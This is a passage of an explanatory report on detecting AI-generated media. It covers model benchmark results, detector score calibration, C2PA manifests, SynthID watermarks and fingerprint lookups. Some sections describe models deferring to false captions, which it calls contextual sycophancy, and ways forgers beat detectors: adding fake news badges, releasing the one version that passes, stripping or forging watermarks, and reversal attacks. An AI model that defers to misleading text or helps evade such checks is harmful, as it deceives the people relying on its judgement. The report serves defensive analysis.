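| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 22.7% | 4.4 | at least 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.2% | 1.5% | 12 | 1.2 |

A "real" answer from Fable 5, one of the two leaders, is very strong evidence, but its "AI" answer is weaker evidence than the average adult's. Fable 5 missed none of the 132 fakes, so its ratio for "real" has no upper limit in this sample. The listed ratio of 34 assumes a true miss rate of 2.3%, about the highest rate consistent with no misses in 132. For Sol, the other leader, "AI" is the stronger answer. Llama 4 Maverick came last, but because it rarely answers "AI", that answer is stronger evidence from it than from Fable 5.

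Suppose that 5% of the portraits an analyst receives are synthetic, or 50 out of 1,000. Fable 5 flags all 50, but it also flags about 216 of the 950 real ones, so only 19% of its flags are right. Sol flags about 44 of the synthetic portraits and 14 of the real ones, so 75% of its flags are right. The table gives the probability that a portrait is synthetic after each answer, at that base rate and two higher ones. The middle row uses 16.3%, the share of images with a Community Note that Chrysidis and colleagues found to be synthetic.

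| Base rate | Fable 5 says "AI" | Sol says "AI" | Fable 5 says "real" | Sol says "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 75% | under 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 16.3% | 46% | 92% | under 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 81% | 98% | under 3% | 12% |

The ratio of 58 rests on a single false alarm in 66 photos, and a second would have cut it to 29. With so few photos, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 8%, which would lower the ratio to about 11 and the 75% to about 36%. When the researchers reran Sol at maximum reasoning effort, it raised no false alarms and its balanced accuracy rose to 94.3%. That is encouraging, but these were the same 66 photos, and nobody can reliably measure a rate this low without testing many more.

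Applying these ratios to real use also assumes that the model behaves the same way at any base rate. Half of the four practice pictures were synthetic, which may have primed the models for a high share of fakes. A chatbot given one holiday photo and no examples may well use a different threshold for calling it synthetic.

### Answers that change and confidence that helps a little

Kim and colleagues repeated the whole test five times, with different practice pictures each time. Across the 19 models, about one portrait in four got a different answer at least once in the six runs. GPT-5.4's accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 82.2%, and even Sol dropped to 84.5% on one run. Fable 5 was the steadiest, with 11.4% of its answers changing.

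Swapping the practice pictures changed 6.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 14.4% of GPT-5.4's. When the researchers instead repeated an identical prompt 15 days later, 1.5% of Sonnet's answers and 11.6% of GPT-5.4's changed. So most of Sonnet's changes came from the new pictures, while many of GPT-5.4's would have happened anyway.

The ratios above come from the main run, which was Fable 5's worst. If Fable 5 also caught every fake on the other runs, its average accuracy of 91.9% on those runs implies a false-alarm rate of about 16% and a ratio of about 6 for an "AI" answer. That is better than 4.4 but still far below Sol's ratio. An analyst can ask a model the same question several times to check whether the answer is stable, but shouldn't multiply the ratios together as if the answers were independent, since the model may make the same mistakes on every run.

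Most of the June models were overconfident, by up to 29 points, and were hardly any surer when they were right than when they were wrong, so their stated confidence was nearly useless. The July leaders did better. Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and it was 8.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. For Fable 5, the difference between right and wrong answers was 9.3 points. Their confidence therefore carries some information, but it was well calibrated on a test where fakes were common. If only 5% of items were fake, four in five of Fable 5's "AI" answers would be wrong, and a stated confidence of 90% would be badly misleading.

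### Newer pictures, video and sound

These numbers all concern clean portraits from two mid-2025 generators. Newer images are harder, at least for older models. *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested six models on portraits from seven generators that ranked near the top in December 2025. The models averaged 80.6% on portraits from Flux.2 Pro but only 50.4%, about chance, on those from Gemini 3. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 65.8% on the Gemini 3 portraits. Models did not do significantly better on portraits from their own company's generator, so a user who suspects that a picture came from Gemini has no particular reason to ask Gemini about it.

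Video is harder still. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,830 authentic clips of wars, disasters and other public events. They gave the first frame of each to nine video generators, much as a forger might animate a news photo, and got 16,056 synthetic clips. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the general-purpose models they tested, with a balanced accuracy of about 63%. On clips from the generator Seedance 2.0, it got 54%. Over the whole set, an "AI" answer from Gemini has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.

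GPT-5.5 caught 79% of the fakes among the portraits but only 3% to 4% among the crisis clips, where it called more than 99% of the authentic ones real. Its verdict of "real" on such a clip is therefore almost no evidence of authenticity, because it gives nearly every fake the same verdict. Liang and colleagues gave the models no labelled examples, so the two tests differ in more than the medium. Part of the problem was GPT-5.5's threshold for calling a clip fake. When the researchers asked for a score instead of a verdict, it ranked synthetic clips above authentic ones 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An analyst can recover some of the lost information by asking for a score and setting its own cut-off, though the ranking is still poor.

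People weren't good at it either. Twenty reviewers labeled synthetic clips as generated 60% of the time and authentic clips as generated 23% of the time, a ratio of 2.6. Gemini caught 34% of a set of 633 synthetic clips that had fooled all five people who saw them, compared with 50% of an otherwise similar mix of clips. So the model did worse on the fakes for which a person most needs a second opinion.

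Those clips were silent, but *MOZAIC* (Raza, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) tested picture and sound together, using short clips of people talking. Every clip came in four versions, with a real or fake face and a real or fake voice, and models had to identify which parts were fake. Guessing would give 25%. The best of 12 models, again Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 35.6%. It correctly labelled 43.6% of the clips with only a fake face and 7.5% of those with only a fake voice.

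The researchers made the fake voices hard to detect. The software changed who seemed to be speaking but kept the words and timing, so the lips still matched. The researchers also passed the real voices through a similar audio process, so that a model couldn't identify the fakes just from traces of processing. Cruder fakes may be easier to detect. Still, when a model judges a clip real, that is probably very little evidence that the voice is real. Purpose-built detectors did far better on the same clips.

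Results for audio alone are also poor. *SEAR* (Wan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six audio models could tell genuine speech recordings from spoofed ones. The best model scored between 45% and 53%, depending on the set of recordings, on a measure that gives the two classes equal weight. The spoofed recordings came from 2019 and 2021 collections, so the latest voice cloning doesn't explain the low scores.

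These results will soon be out of date, as the four weeks between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are newer than any model in these tests and may well do better. But a user can't assume that they have the same bias as their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all come from one company, yet their false-alarm rates on the portraits ranged from under 20% to 68%.

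### Reasons that follow the verdict

A model may label a portrait AI-generated and give overly smooth skin as the reason. That reason adds evidence beyond the label only if the model would be less likely to give it when the label is wrong.

Kim and colleagues checked this with 3,738 one-sentence reasons, which another model sorted by the cues they mentioned. The most common cue, "too smooth", appeared in about half of them. Answers that mentioned smoothness were right 24 percentage points more often than answers overall on synthetic portraits, but 78 points less often on real ones. For answers that mentioned "natural" or "realistic", accuracy was 73 points lower on synthetic portraits and 17 points higher on real ones. A model calls the skin too smooth when it has answered "AI" and the face natural when it has answered "real", whichever kind of portrait it was shown.

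Some link between reasons and verdicts is unavoidable, because anyone who explains a verdict will mention things that support it. A better test compares answers that gave the same verdict. Among "AI" answers, those that cited smoothness were right 12 points more often than those that didn't. Among "real" answers, those that cited skin texture were right 26 points more often, while those that cited "natural" showed little measurable difference. The reasons are therefore some evidence of whether a verdict is right, and concrete details seem to be better evidence than general impressions. These results may still overstate the reasons' value, because the comparison pools all 19 models and better models may simply mention different things.

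Almost none of the models' reasons mentioned intuition or doubt, while 49% of the adults said they had relied partly on a feeling. One of the best June models called an AI-generated portrait natural with a confidence of 95.

As a mild counterpoint, Salamon and colleagues report that a researcher read the explanations six models gave for ten portraits and found no invented details. But this was one person's judgement of a very small set, and a detail can be present without being a sign of AI. Many real people have smooth skin in photos, for example. The same audit found that the wrong answers also came with coherent reasoning, which makes them hard to spot.

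For audio, Wan and colleagues checked models' stated reasons against acoustic measurements. When asked to pick the acoustic feature that most strongly indicated spoofing, the models did no better than chance, about 25%. Yet the wording of their explanations closely resembled that of the reference explanations. Giving the models measurements from the right recording made their explanations better grounded but did not consistently improve their verdicts. When the researchers substituted measurements from a different recording, the error rate rose by 18 to 30 points. A model may therefore write fluently about "unnatural spectral energy" that isn't in the recording.

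An analyst shouldn't give its own written reasons any weight beyond the verdict unless somebody can check them. Lead Stories observed that the White House emblem behind the fake Vance differed from the real one, which is a useful reason because anyone can compare the two. "The lighting feels off" is not useful because it gives a reader nothing specific to check. If a model's explanation names a particular hand, sign or shadow, it makes sense to zoom in on it.

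### How accompanying text changes what a model sees

A picture sent to a chatbot usually comes with a caption or a post, and the analyst may add search results. This text can override the image, a failure that Lai and Huang (2026) call contextual sycophancy in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*. They tested what models say a picture shows, which is closer to asking whether the caption is right than whether AI made the file.

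The researchers used 499 ordinary photos and 499 strange images, such as one of somebody putting salt in their coffee. They paired each image with a question and one sentence that was true, false or irrelevant. For the strange images, the false sentence described what one would normally expect, such as sugar in the coffee. The researchers instructed the model to trust the image if the sentence contradicted it.

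GPT-5.1 did worst. On the strange images, its accuracy was 26.3% without any text and 7.9% with the false sentence, and its answer matched the false sentence in 92% of cases. These figures need careful interpretation because many of the questions ask what is *usually* the case. One asks what food people usually heat in a microwave and counts "ice cream" as correct because the picture shows it, though "leftovers" would be a reasonable answer. The ordinary photos give cleaner evidence because the false sentence contradicts both the image and common sense. On those, GPT-5.1's accuracy still fell from 64.0% without text to 39.1% with the false sentence.

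The other five models did better on the strange images with the false sentence than without it. Only the prompts with that sentence included an instruction to trust the image, which may have made it clearer what the question was testing. The sentence itself may also have helped some models work out what they were looking at.

Lai and Huang tried many ways of protecting GPT-5.1 from the false sentence on the strange images. A selection:

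| What GPT-5.1 had to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Look at image and text together, trusting the image in a conflict | 7.9% |
| Describe the image first, with the text in view | 24.5% |
| Heed an explicit warning about fabricated text | 48.5% |
| Follow a strong instruction to ignore conflicting text | 57.3% |
| List the visual and the textual evidence separately, then answer | 73.5% |
| Describe the image without the text, then compare the two in a second step | 84.2% |

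In the last method, the model describes what it sees before it reads the text. Hiding the text accounts for part of the gain, because the same two steps with the text visible throughout reached 63.7%. The second step also matters, because the description alone, treated as the answer, scored 49.7%.

Asking for a description before showing the caption doesn't always help. Two of the six models did better with the image and text together under some of the simpler prompts. The effect also depends on which model writes the false sentences. Gemini wrote the original sentences, and when GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the strange images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with image and text together was 68.0% instead of 7.9%. On those images the two-step method still helped GPT-5.1, but it made three other models worse. Anyone who builds an analyst on a particular model should test both arrangements on that model,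 using captions like those it will process. Without such a test, the two-step method is a reasonable default, and it requires one extra call.

Something similar happens when models judge whether a video is synthetic. Liang and colleagues added a made-up news badge to clips and showed them to multimodal models that other researchers had trained to detect AI-generated video. The models caught 30% of the synthetic clips without the badge and 14% with it, though the scene was the same. A forger can add a badge in seconds, so it is worth also inspecting a copy with any logo cropped out.

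## How much is a detector's score worth?

An analyst with tools can send the file to a detector instead of relying on looking. The detector returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. Purpose-built detectors did far better than general-purpose models on the talking-head clips described above, so the score can be useful, but it is easy to misread.

### What a detector measures

Detectors mostly look for traces that people can't see. A camera's sensor adds faint noise to every photo, and saving the photo as a JPEG leaves a compression pattern. A generated picture never passed through a sensor. Many generators also build a picture by enlarging a smaller one, which leaves regular patterns that software can reveal by separating fine detail from coarse.

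*Beyond Real or Fake* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with two parts. One part filters out most of the visible content and leaves the noise. The other represents what the scene contains, since an inserted object may not fit its surroundings. AI retouching can destroy the camera's traces across the whole picture even when it changes nothing in the scene.

Some video detectors score individual frames and average the results, while others track changes between frames. A detector can also check whether the lips match the sound, because a speaker's lips should close on a "b" or a "p". The fake voices in the talking-head clips would pass that check because they kept the original timing.

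For synthetic voices, Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, trained a separate small classifier for each of five flaws:

- jumps in pitch, or pitch that varies too little
- a muffled, over-smoothed sound
- errors in phase, meaning how the components of the sound wave line up in time
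- sudden drops in loudness or unnaturally clean silences
- thin, artificial tones

Most detectors learn from labelled examples instead of using named cues like these. Their developers train them until synthetic items get high scores and authentic ones get low scores, and there may be nobody who knows exactly which traces a detector uses. The raw score can be any number, positive or negative. A final step often converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which makes it look like a probability.

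### Why 0.9 doesn't mean 90%

The probability that an item is fake depends on the base rate, and a detector's score doesn't take into account whether the user is checking holiday photos or viral war footage. The scores may also be badly calibrated. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors and general-purpose models on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 fake and 21 real. The commercial detector Hive scored only 24 of the 79 fakes above 0.5, but in random pairs of one fake and one real image, it gave the fake the higher score 90% of the time. Its scores separated fakes from real images well, but 0.5 was the wrong threshold. In that test, a score of 0.3 may well have been evidence that an image was fake.

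Forensic scientists have a standard way to deal with this, called the likelihood ratio. To judge whether a recorded voice is a suspect's, an examiner uses software that scores how similar the two voices are. The examiner also runs the software on pairs of recordings known to come from the same speaker and pairs known to come from different speakers. The likelihood ratio is how often a score like the one in the case turns up among the same-speaker pairs, divided by how often it turns up among the different-speaker pairs. The court then combines that ratio with the other evidence.

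The same method works for a detector. Suppose an analyst's developers run one on 1,000 known synthetic items and 1,000 known authentic ones, and count the scores. The figures here are invented.

| Detector's score | Synthetic items | Authentic items | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 14 | 424 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 53 | 268 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 143 | 192 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 279 | 92 | 3.0 |
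| 0.95 to 1 | 511 | 24 | 21 |

A score of 0.9 is in the fourth row, so it roughly triples the odds that the item is fake. A score of 0.7 is mild evidence that the item is authentic, although most users would read it as "probably fake". If the detector returned only "AI" for any score above 0.5, that verdict would have a ratio of about 3, and the analyst could not tell a 0.6 from a 0.99.

Wide bands are crude, and narrow ones may contain too few items for a reliable count. Examiners therefore often fit a smooth curve to each set of scores. They then calculate the ratio by dividing the height of one curve by the height of the other at the observed score. *An algorithm for forensic toolmark comparisons* (2023) explains this calculation for the marks that tools leave at crime scenes.

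One of the methods that Negroni and colleagues tested assumes that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio then rises in a straight line with the raw score:

log(likelihood ratio) = *a* × raw score + *b*

Here *a* is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the square of the standard deviation they share, and *b* is −*a* times the midpoint between the averages. In the invented example, synthetic items have an average raw score of 3 and authentic ones −1, with a standard deviation of 2. So *a* is 4/4 = 1, the midpoint is 1, and *b* is −1. A displayed score of 0.9 corresponds to a raw score of 2.2, because the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1 is 2.2. The log ratio is therefore 1 × 2.2 − 1 = 1.2, and the ratio is 3.3.

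For an image with a Community Note, a likelihood ratio of 3.3 raises the probability that it is synthetic from the base rate of 16.3% to 39%, well below 90%.

### When the ratio stops being true

The ratio is reliable only if the known items resemble the item at hand. Negroni and colleagues tried four sets of recordings for converting their classifiers' scores into ratios. Only one set, which pooled the output of several real speech generators, produced acceptable ratios. The recordings used to train the classifiers, which were real speech with flaws added by software, did not. With the pooled set, 50 fakes from each generator were enough, and adding more made little difference.

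The most obvious problem is that detectors can fail on videos from new generators. *DF26* (2026) tested two detectors that analyse changes over time. On an older collection of deepfakes, they ranked a random fake above a random real video 94% and 92% of the time. On videos from newer generators, those figures fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 63%.

The invented detector is about as good as the second of these was on the older videos. Suppose a new generator appears whose output gets an average raw score of 0 instead of 3. The detector's ranking then becomes about as poor as the second detector's was on the new videos, and the scores are worth much less:

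| Displayed score | Worth on the old generators | Worth on the new generator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 to 1 for authentic | 1.5 to 1 for authentic |
| 0.9 | 3.3 to 1 for synthetic | 2 to 1 for synthetic |
| 0.99 | 36 to 1 for synthetic | 3.6 to 1 for synthetic |

Low scores lose the most value as evidence. An analyst that still uses the old ratios will treat a score of 0.1 as strong evidence of authenticity when it is almost none. That is a good reason to be especially wary of a low score on a video that could have come from a recent generator.

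The voice classifiers show one way this happens. When Negroni and colleagues tested them on newer synthetic speech, the flaws in loudness had almost vanished, though over-smoothing and phase errors remained. Some authentic recordings from the internet also set off individual classifiers, so the curve for authentic items can shift too.

Detectors are also less reliable on copies, because some of the traces disappear each time someone uploads a recording, compresses it or films it from a screen. The human rights organisation WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious media from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts. Wojciak and anlen (2025) report in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that one clip it received, of Israeli strikes on a Tehran street, was a recording of security-camera footage playing on a monitor. In another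 case, a video of the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky had too low a resolution for the detectors to give a conclusive result. The file of an alleged WhatsApp conversation involving Evo Morales, Bolivia's former president, was a recording of the audio playing on another device.

Some additions cause false alarms. A detector flagged a video used as evidence against protesters in Georgia because somebody had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle around a key area. The experts recognised these as ordinary editing.

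Detectors also do badly on people and places that were rare in their training data. The Force's experts found that tools were less accurate on Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic because the training data lacked them. In Ghana, detectors gave uncertain results on a suspected deepfake of a politician. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) attributes this partly to compression and partly to the politician's darker skin. In Sudan, detectors couldn't determine whether a walkie-talkie recording of commanders ordering attacks on civilians was genuine, because they had never been trained on walkie-talkie audio.

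Many video detectors need a face to analyze. Several forensic teams ran into this limit with a manipulated video of the bombing of Tehran's Evin prison, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Detection Was Built for Faces*. Fakes often show explosions, fires or floods, and a low score on such a video may only mean that it contained nothing the detector could analyze.

The cases WITNESS receives are ones that local fact-checkers couldn't resolve, so they don't show how often detectors fail on ordinary uploads. Detectors can do very well on easy material. In *TRIED* (2026), anlen and Wojciak give the example of a deepfake in which a former adviser to Ukraine's president speaks straight to the camera, with clear sound and no background noise. But an analyst is more likely to need help with hard cases.

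Developers can partly correct for compression by compressing their known items in the same way as the suspicious file, running the detector again and calculating new ratios. If the two curves then overlap almost completely, the score is worth almost nothing for that kind of copy. Developers can't make a similar correction for a generator if they don't have samples of its output.

### What the tests found

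In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) "speculate" that proprietary image and video detectors could be around 95% accurate, as long as the detector covers the generator and nobody has tried to fool the detector. This optimistic estimate gives a likelihood ratio of 19 if both kinds of error are equally common. For off-the-shelf image detectors, they cite research that found a precision below 70% on difficult images, meaning that more than 30% of the flagged images were real. In a test with equal numbers of real and fake images, a precision of 70% would give a likelihood ratio of only 2.3.

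The New York Times ran more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots in early 2026. Stuart Thompson reports in *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) that many tools caught a simple AI-generated photo of two people laughing, though ChatGPT failed to identify it as AI-generated just after generating it. The tools had more trouble with an image of an invented seaside port. Few could analyse video, and those that could had mixed results.

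The tools did better on audio. Seven could check it, and the best two, Sensity and Resemble.ai, recognised synthetic voices and music even after heavy alteration. The tools also recognised the real voices. These results are more encouraging than the WITNESS cases, where background noise, overlapping voices and poor copies often left the experts unsure. Young and colleagues also consider audio difficult, because voices, languages and recording quality vary so much. Good results on a clean file from a well-known voice generator may not carry over to a leaked phone call.

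Overall, the tools in the Times test were better at recognising real images than fake ones, so a flag from them is usually stronger evidence than a pass. Most also missed partial edits, including an altered photo of an arrested woman that the White House had posted.

Deshmukh and colleagues provide enough detail to calculate ratios. Their images included face swaps, stills from generated videos and small AI edits to real photos, and 78 of the 100 were at most 256 pixels on the longer side. These are the results for four commercial detectors, using 0.5 as the cut-off:

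| Detector | Fakes caught | False alarms | "AI" favours synthetic by | "Real" favours authentic by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 98.7% | 14.3% | 6.9 | 67 |
| Reality Defender | 83.5% | 9.5% | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| TruthScan | 35.4% | none | at least 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Hive | 30.4% | none | at least 2.3 | 1.4 |

With only 21 real images, a detector that raised no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 13%, which is where the "at least" figures come from. The 67 is just as uncertain because it depends on a single missed fake. The top two detectors are clearly useful on hard images, but their "AI" verdicts, like Fable 5's, are weaker evidence than their catch rates suggest.

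Accuracy alone would have hidden how badly some of the worst tools performed. One open-source detector got 81% of the images right by calling nearly everything fake, including 19 of the 21 real ones. Always answering "fake" would have scored 79%. Claude Opus 4.8 had wrongly flagged 68% of the real portraits in the earlier test, but here it flagged none of the real images and caught only 35% of the fakes. The two tests used different prompts and pictures, so a general-purpose model's bias in one test is a poor guide to its bias in another.

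These 2026 results fit an older pattern. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected images, audio and video that had circulated in 2024, and found that detectors with high scores on academic collections did much worse on this material. Generators have changed since then, so its exact figures are no longer a guide to current tools.

### What counts as AI-generated

A ratio also depends on which alternative the analyst has in mind. For *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (2026), Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, used AI to make two altered versions of each of 15 authentic photos connected with the war in Iran. One version had better lighting and a blurred background. The other had a changed meaning, such as a ship that was now sinking. The researchers then ran all 45 images through five detectors. The table shows how many images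 four of the detectors flagged in each group of 15. It leaves out the fifth, Hive, because NewsGuard gives conflicting figures for it on the last group.

| Tool | Untouched photos | Light AI retouching | Meaning changed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

AI or Not looks excellent at telling an untouched photo from a deceptive edit, where its flag has a ratio of 15. But if the alternative to a deceptive edit is a truthful photo that somebody brightened with AI, the ratio is 15/13, or about 1.2. The flag is strong evidence that AI altered the file but hardly any evidence that the picture is deceptive. ScamAI flagged more of the harmless edits than the deceptive ones. Because phones and editing apps retouch more and more photos with AI, the comparison with harmless edits will often be the relevant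 one.

The tools are also designed to flag different things. Sightengine's founder told NewsGuard that its basic model looks for fully generated or heavily edited images, while ScamAI's co-founder said that even a filter should count. The tools gave conflicting results on 35 of the 45 images. Some of these conflicts come from errors, but others come from the differences in what each tool is meant to detect.

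### The errors of a trusted detector

In March 2026, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to disprove rumours that an Iranian missile had killed or maimed him. The detector Hive gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated, and people shared the result as proof that he was dead. Comparisons with other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. Blachez and colleagues think a filter or light edit that blurred the background probably caused the error.

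Hive's mistake was more persuasive because the tool was reasonable to trust. It raised no false alarms on the real images in either of the two tests above, and the news site iAfrica reports that NewsGuard uses it for first assessments.

Young and colleagues describe a paradox in which people trust detectors more as they improve, so the remaining errors do more damage. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that a video is fake. A false alarm from a detector with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises that to 25%, while a ratio of 50 raises it to 85%. Young and colleagues worry most about the opposite error, in which a highly trusted detector passes a fake as real.

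Better detectors are still worth using. They make fewer errors, and if a detector's ratio is right, users who trust it will be correct more often overall. But people may trust it more than its ratio justifies, or stop checking anything else. A forger can also choose which fake to release. If a detector misses 5% of fakes, and a forger makes 20 versions whose chances of passing are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The forger can publish that one, so the 5% miss rate no longer applies to the fakes the public sees.

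Young and colleagues recommend giving trusted partners access to detectors through services that limit the number of queries and hide the confidence score, since scores help an attacker learn how to beat the detector. Hiding the score would make an analyst's job harder, because a verdict alone leaves out much of the evidence. A developer could instead give trusted users a few broad score bands, each with its own likelihood ratio. This would still leak some information to an attacker, but less than an exact score would.

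Trust in detectors also gives people a reason to fake detector results. After a strike on Tehran in March 2026, an X user posted colourful "heatmaps" as evidence that a photojournalist's authentic pictures were AI-generated. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reports that the heatmaps appear to be fabricated. In a second case, an account "analysed" a New York Times photo using a screenshot of an Instagram post, so the compression it found had no bearing on whether the original was authentic. If a user sends a screenshot of a detector's result, the analyst should run the detector on the best copy of the file it can find.

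## What do watermarks and signed metadata prove, and what does their absence prove?

A provenance signal is information that a camera, an editing program or an AI generator deliberately adds to a file to record where the file came from. A detector instead looks for traces that a generator left by accident. A provenance signal is often much stronger evidence than a detector's score, but it usually supports a narrower conclusion than users assume. An analyst can usually learn very little from the absence of a signal, especially if somebody made the file to deceive.

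### How a signed manifest works

Most photos carry metadata, such as the date and the camera model. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, so an analyst can't rely on it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body that Microsoft helped found, designed signed metadata that reveals tampering. The signed record is called a C2PA manifest, or a Content Credential in material for the public.

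The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, gives the example of somebody taking a photo with a camera that supports the standard. The camera builds the manifest in four steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are separate statements about the photo, such as which camera took it.
2. It calculates a hash of the photo and adds it as another assertion. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the data, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different string.
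3. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have.
4. It embeds the assertions, the claim and the signature in the image file.

If someone later edits the photo in a program that supports the standard, the program can add its own manifest that refers to the first, so the file carries a history of changes. AI generators use the same system to record that a picture is synthetic.

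To check a file, an analyst runs software called a validator, whose steps Young and colleagues describe in their Microsoft study. The validator looks for a signed manifest, then checks that the signature is valid and that the signer's certificate, a kind of digital identity card, is on a trust list. Finally, it recomputes the photo's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. The hashes differ if somebody has changed the photo since it was signed, and the signature fails if somebody has changed an assertion.

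A manifest that passes validation shows whose key signed the file, and that neither the picture nor the statements about it have changed since. It doesn't show that the statements were true or that the scene was what it seemed. A camera that signs its footage would have signed the 1967 Patterson–Gimlin film whether the creature was an animal or a person in a costume. C2PA deliberately leaves such judgements to the viewer, and how useful a manifest is depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer.

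People can still post a validly signed photo with a false caption, but the signed details can show that the caption is false. If a photo is captioned as last night's attack and a manifest from a trustworthy camera dates it to 2023, the caption is wrong. Much misleading media is authentic but miscaptioned, so this may turn out to be the more valuable use of manifests.

### Marks inside the picture or sound

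Metadata is easy to lose. Some social media sites remove it when a user uploads a file, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. An invisible watermark lasts longer because it is part of the picture or sound. In Google DeepMind's SynthID, an encoder makes tiny changes to the pixels of an image or video, or to the frequencies of a sound. People can't notice the changes, but a matching decoder can search a file for them and report whether it detects the mark with confidence.

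A watermark can hold much less information than a manifest. It may hold little more than an ID number, which the company can use to look up a stored manifest. Watermark detection is also probabilistic, unlike checking whether a hash matches.

Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, cites a test that DeepMind ran on a version of the image watermark for outside partners. After the worst alterations in the test, the decoder found 99.72% of the marks, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. Dividing 99.72% by the decoder's false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives a likelihood ratio of nearly 1,000, far above that of any detector discussed so far. An analyst who thought there was a 5% chance that a SynthID tool had processed an image would raise that estimate to 98% on finding the mark.

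These are the developer's own figures, and they don't measure the checker the public uses. A determined opponent may also do more damage than the alterations in the test. Young and colleagues cite research in which other teams removed leading watermarks almost perfectly, with little harm to the image or sound. They add that forgers can sometimes put a watermark on media that shouldn't have one.

Visible marks are even weaker evidence, because anyone can crop out a logo or paste one in, including the Content Credentials icon. An analyst should treat a visible "AI-generated" badge as unverified image content and as a reason to look for signed metadata.

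### Fingerprint lookups

A company computes a fingerprint from a picture or recording and stores it in a database, not in the file. The hash in a manifest changes completely after the smallest edit, but a fingerprint is meant to stay the same, or nearly the same, when somebody converts the file or lowers its quality. One method divides the picture into squares and summarises each. When an analyst submits a copy, the software computes its fingerprint and searches for a match. Platforms already use fingerprints to find copyrighted videos and known images of child abuse.

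A fingerprint match means that somebody registered a very similar item earlier. This helps most when the database also holds the original, because the analyst can compare the two versions. But two different pictures sometimes share a fingerprint, and a small edit, such as a changed word on a protester's sign, may reverse a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. Young and colleagues therefore want a person to review the matches. If the lookup finds nothing, the database may not hold anything similar, or somebody may have altered the copy, perhaps invisibly, to avoid a match.

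### Which results support a firm conclusion

Young and colleagues also worked out what an analyst could conclude if a company used manifests, watermarks and fingerprints together. They imagined a generator that runs in a secure data centre, signs every file, watermarks it and stores its fingerprint. Both the watermark and the fingerprint lead to a stored copy of the manifest.

Each check can have several results. For example, the attached manifest may be missing, or its hash may not match the file. The decoder may find a watermark that points to a manifest missing from the database. The researchers identified 60 combinations of results that attacks and errors could produce. Of these, 20 give high confidence that the file is the one the company signed and that the statements about it are unchanged.

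An analyst can reach high confidence by two routes:

- In 16 of the combinations, the file has a valid manifest with a matching hash. This is enough whatever the watermark and fingerprint checks return.
- In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash does match the file.

A watermark is useful when somebody has stripped the manifest or replaced it with a false one. A fingerprint alone is not enough for high confidence.

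In 12 of the remaining 40 combinations, the analyst can't assert anything about the file's origin. In the other 28, the analyst has some evidence but low confidence.

The 60 combinations aren't equally common, so "20 of 60" doesn't mean a third of all files. The researchers expect that an analyst will find no signal in most files until more companies adopt C2PA. Both routes also require an exact match. When a platform recompresses a picture, the hash changes, and even an intact watermark then gives only a low-confidence result. An analyst that works from social media copies will therefore rarely get a higher-confidence result.

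"Low confidence" here means only that the analyst can't be sure this exact file is the one the company signed. A SynthID mark on a recompressed copy is still strong evidence that an AI tool processed some version of the picture, which is often what the user wants to know.

Microsoft's researchers made a cryptographic match the test for high confidence, which is perhaps unsurprising because Microsoft co-founded C2PA. The test is reasonable, because watermark and fingerprint matches can both be mistaken. But the researchers expect the most capable attackers, such as intelligence services, to be able to defeat all of these methods.

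### Turning the signals around

A reversal attack makes authentic media test as synthetic, or synthetic media test as authentic. Attackers can sometimes do this by removing or forging the signals, but one of the simplest reversal attacks leaves every signal accurate.

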